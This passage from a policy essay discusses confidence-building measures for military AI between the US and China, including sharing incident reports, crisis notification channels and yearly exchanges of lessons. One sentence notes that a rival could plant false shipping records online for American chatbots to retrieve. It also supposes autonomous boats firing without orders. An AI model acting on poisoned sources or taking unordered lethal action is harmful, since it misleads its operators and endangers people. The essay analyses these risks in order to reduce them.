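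With its secrets removed, the report would still help China if Chinese analysts also ask chatbots about ships, because they could apply the remedy whatever model they use. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports Shen Yi's view that military AI creates risks when speed takes precedence over verification, a danger the remedy addresses. Sharing the report would help the United States too, because a Chinese chatbot could one day give wrong information about a ship with an American crew. The lesson could still be worth sending even if it looks obvious, because comparable errors had reportedly happened before, and knowing about the problem had evidently not been enough for American forces.

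The report reveals no algorithm, model or secret data. China could misuse it by planting false shipping records online for American chatbots to find, but any competent intelligence service could think of that on its own, and the press has already described how the chatbot mixed open and secret sources.

The ship report is much easier to write than the buoy report. Its lesson is about office procedure and its secrets are about sources and tools, so a careful editor can separate them. In the buoy report, the lesson is itself the secret. Rivals that want to try exchanging safety reports might therefore do well to start with mistakes in staff work and leave weapons for later.

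### In a crisis

The workshop in Washington that Founders Pledge helped fund ended with a scenario set in 2030. In it, China holds live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, American ships and aircraft arrive to support the Philippines, and both sides have many autonomous systems in the area. Participants imagined how events would unfold with different confidence-building measures already in place.

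Suppose in the middle of all this an American drone boat fires on a Chinese patrol craft by mistake. A report within 48 hours would come far too late. The Defense Telephone Link would be no faster unless the two sides dropped its notice period. A civilian channel might stay open during a quarrel between the armed forces, but it would still need someone in Beijing to answer. The Straits Times cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

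If Freeman is right, the form should not require a conversation. The United States could send it as text to a desk staffed day and night, and a Chinese official could read it and pass it upwards without agreeing to anything. American crews could also broadcast the same words by radio to nearby ships, in case the desk's staff were slow to pass it on. The message would be more believable if the boat did something radar could confirm, such as turning away and stopping.

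Both sides would have to practise exchanging notifications in calmer times. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency traffic on their channel, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has suggested joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks. Officers could fill in notifications for invented incidents, which would expose delays and bad translations without revealing anything about real weapons.

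### When the rival caused it

Now suppose State B had been jamming A's patrol boat when the boat sank the buoy, and the false signals confused the boat's software. A might suspect this within an hour but could not be sure. If A blamed B in the notification, it would be making an accusation it was unsure of and telling B that the jamming had worked.

Elmgren and Koh leave attribution out of their channel, which should keep it from filling up with accusations. But they also exclude incidents that clearly come from a hostile state, so A would need to know the cause before it could tell whether the channel applied. It would be safer to let a notification stand whatever the cause turns out to be. A would say that the boat fired without orders and that its gun is off, and diplomats could handle the argument about jamming.

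A would have good reason to leave this failure out of its safety reports, because B already knows what signals it sent and would learn only how well they worked. But B lost a buoy because of its own jamming, and might want to know whether the boat could target a crewed ship next time. A joint review could address that concern by discussing conduct instead of software, for example by asking both sides not to jam armed boats near other vessels.

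Sisson's proposal addresses the most dangerous form of interference by allowing only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. The rule could not prevent a malfunction, but it would make an apology easier to understand. If a government's software launched such an attack by itself, the government could call it a failure by a standard both sides had already accepted.

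### When nobody else saw it

The designs do least for the fault on A's test range. The 48-hour proposal excludes it because nothing broke. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition, it needed no urgent response, though they leave room for routine exchanges of technical information. Godek and Elmgren's dialogue would also cover it as part of routine information sharing, but A would have to choose to raise it. Shoker and colleagues did not settle how to verify such reports.

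A and B could agree to bring exactly two lessons each to every yearly review. Each lesson would describe a class of failure and its remedy, and would be shared once the fault had been repaired. Because the number is fixed, B could not use it to estimate how often A's boats fail. Neither side would have to claim that it had reported everything, so an unreported fault would not show that it had lied.

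A would choose its two least revealing lessons, and B would do the same, so in the first year they might exchange advice that both navies already followed. But each would see what the other had brought, and the following year A could answer a useful lesson with a better one, or a useless lesson with another useless one. If A stopped after two years of useless lessons, it would have given away only four pieces of advice about faults it had already repaired.
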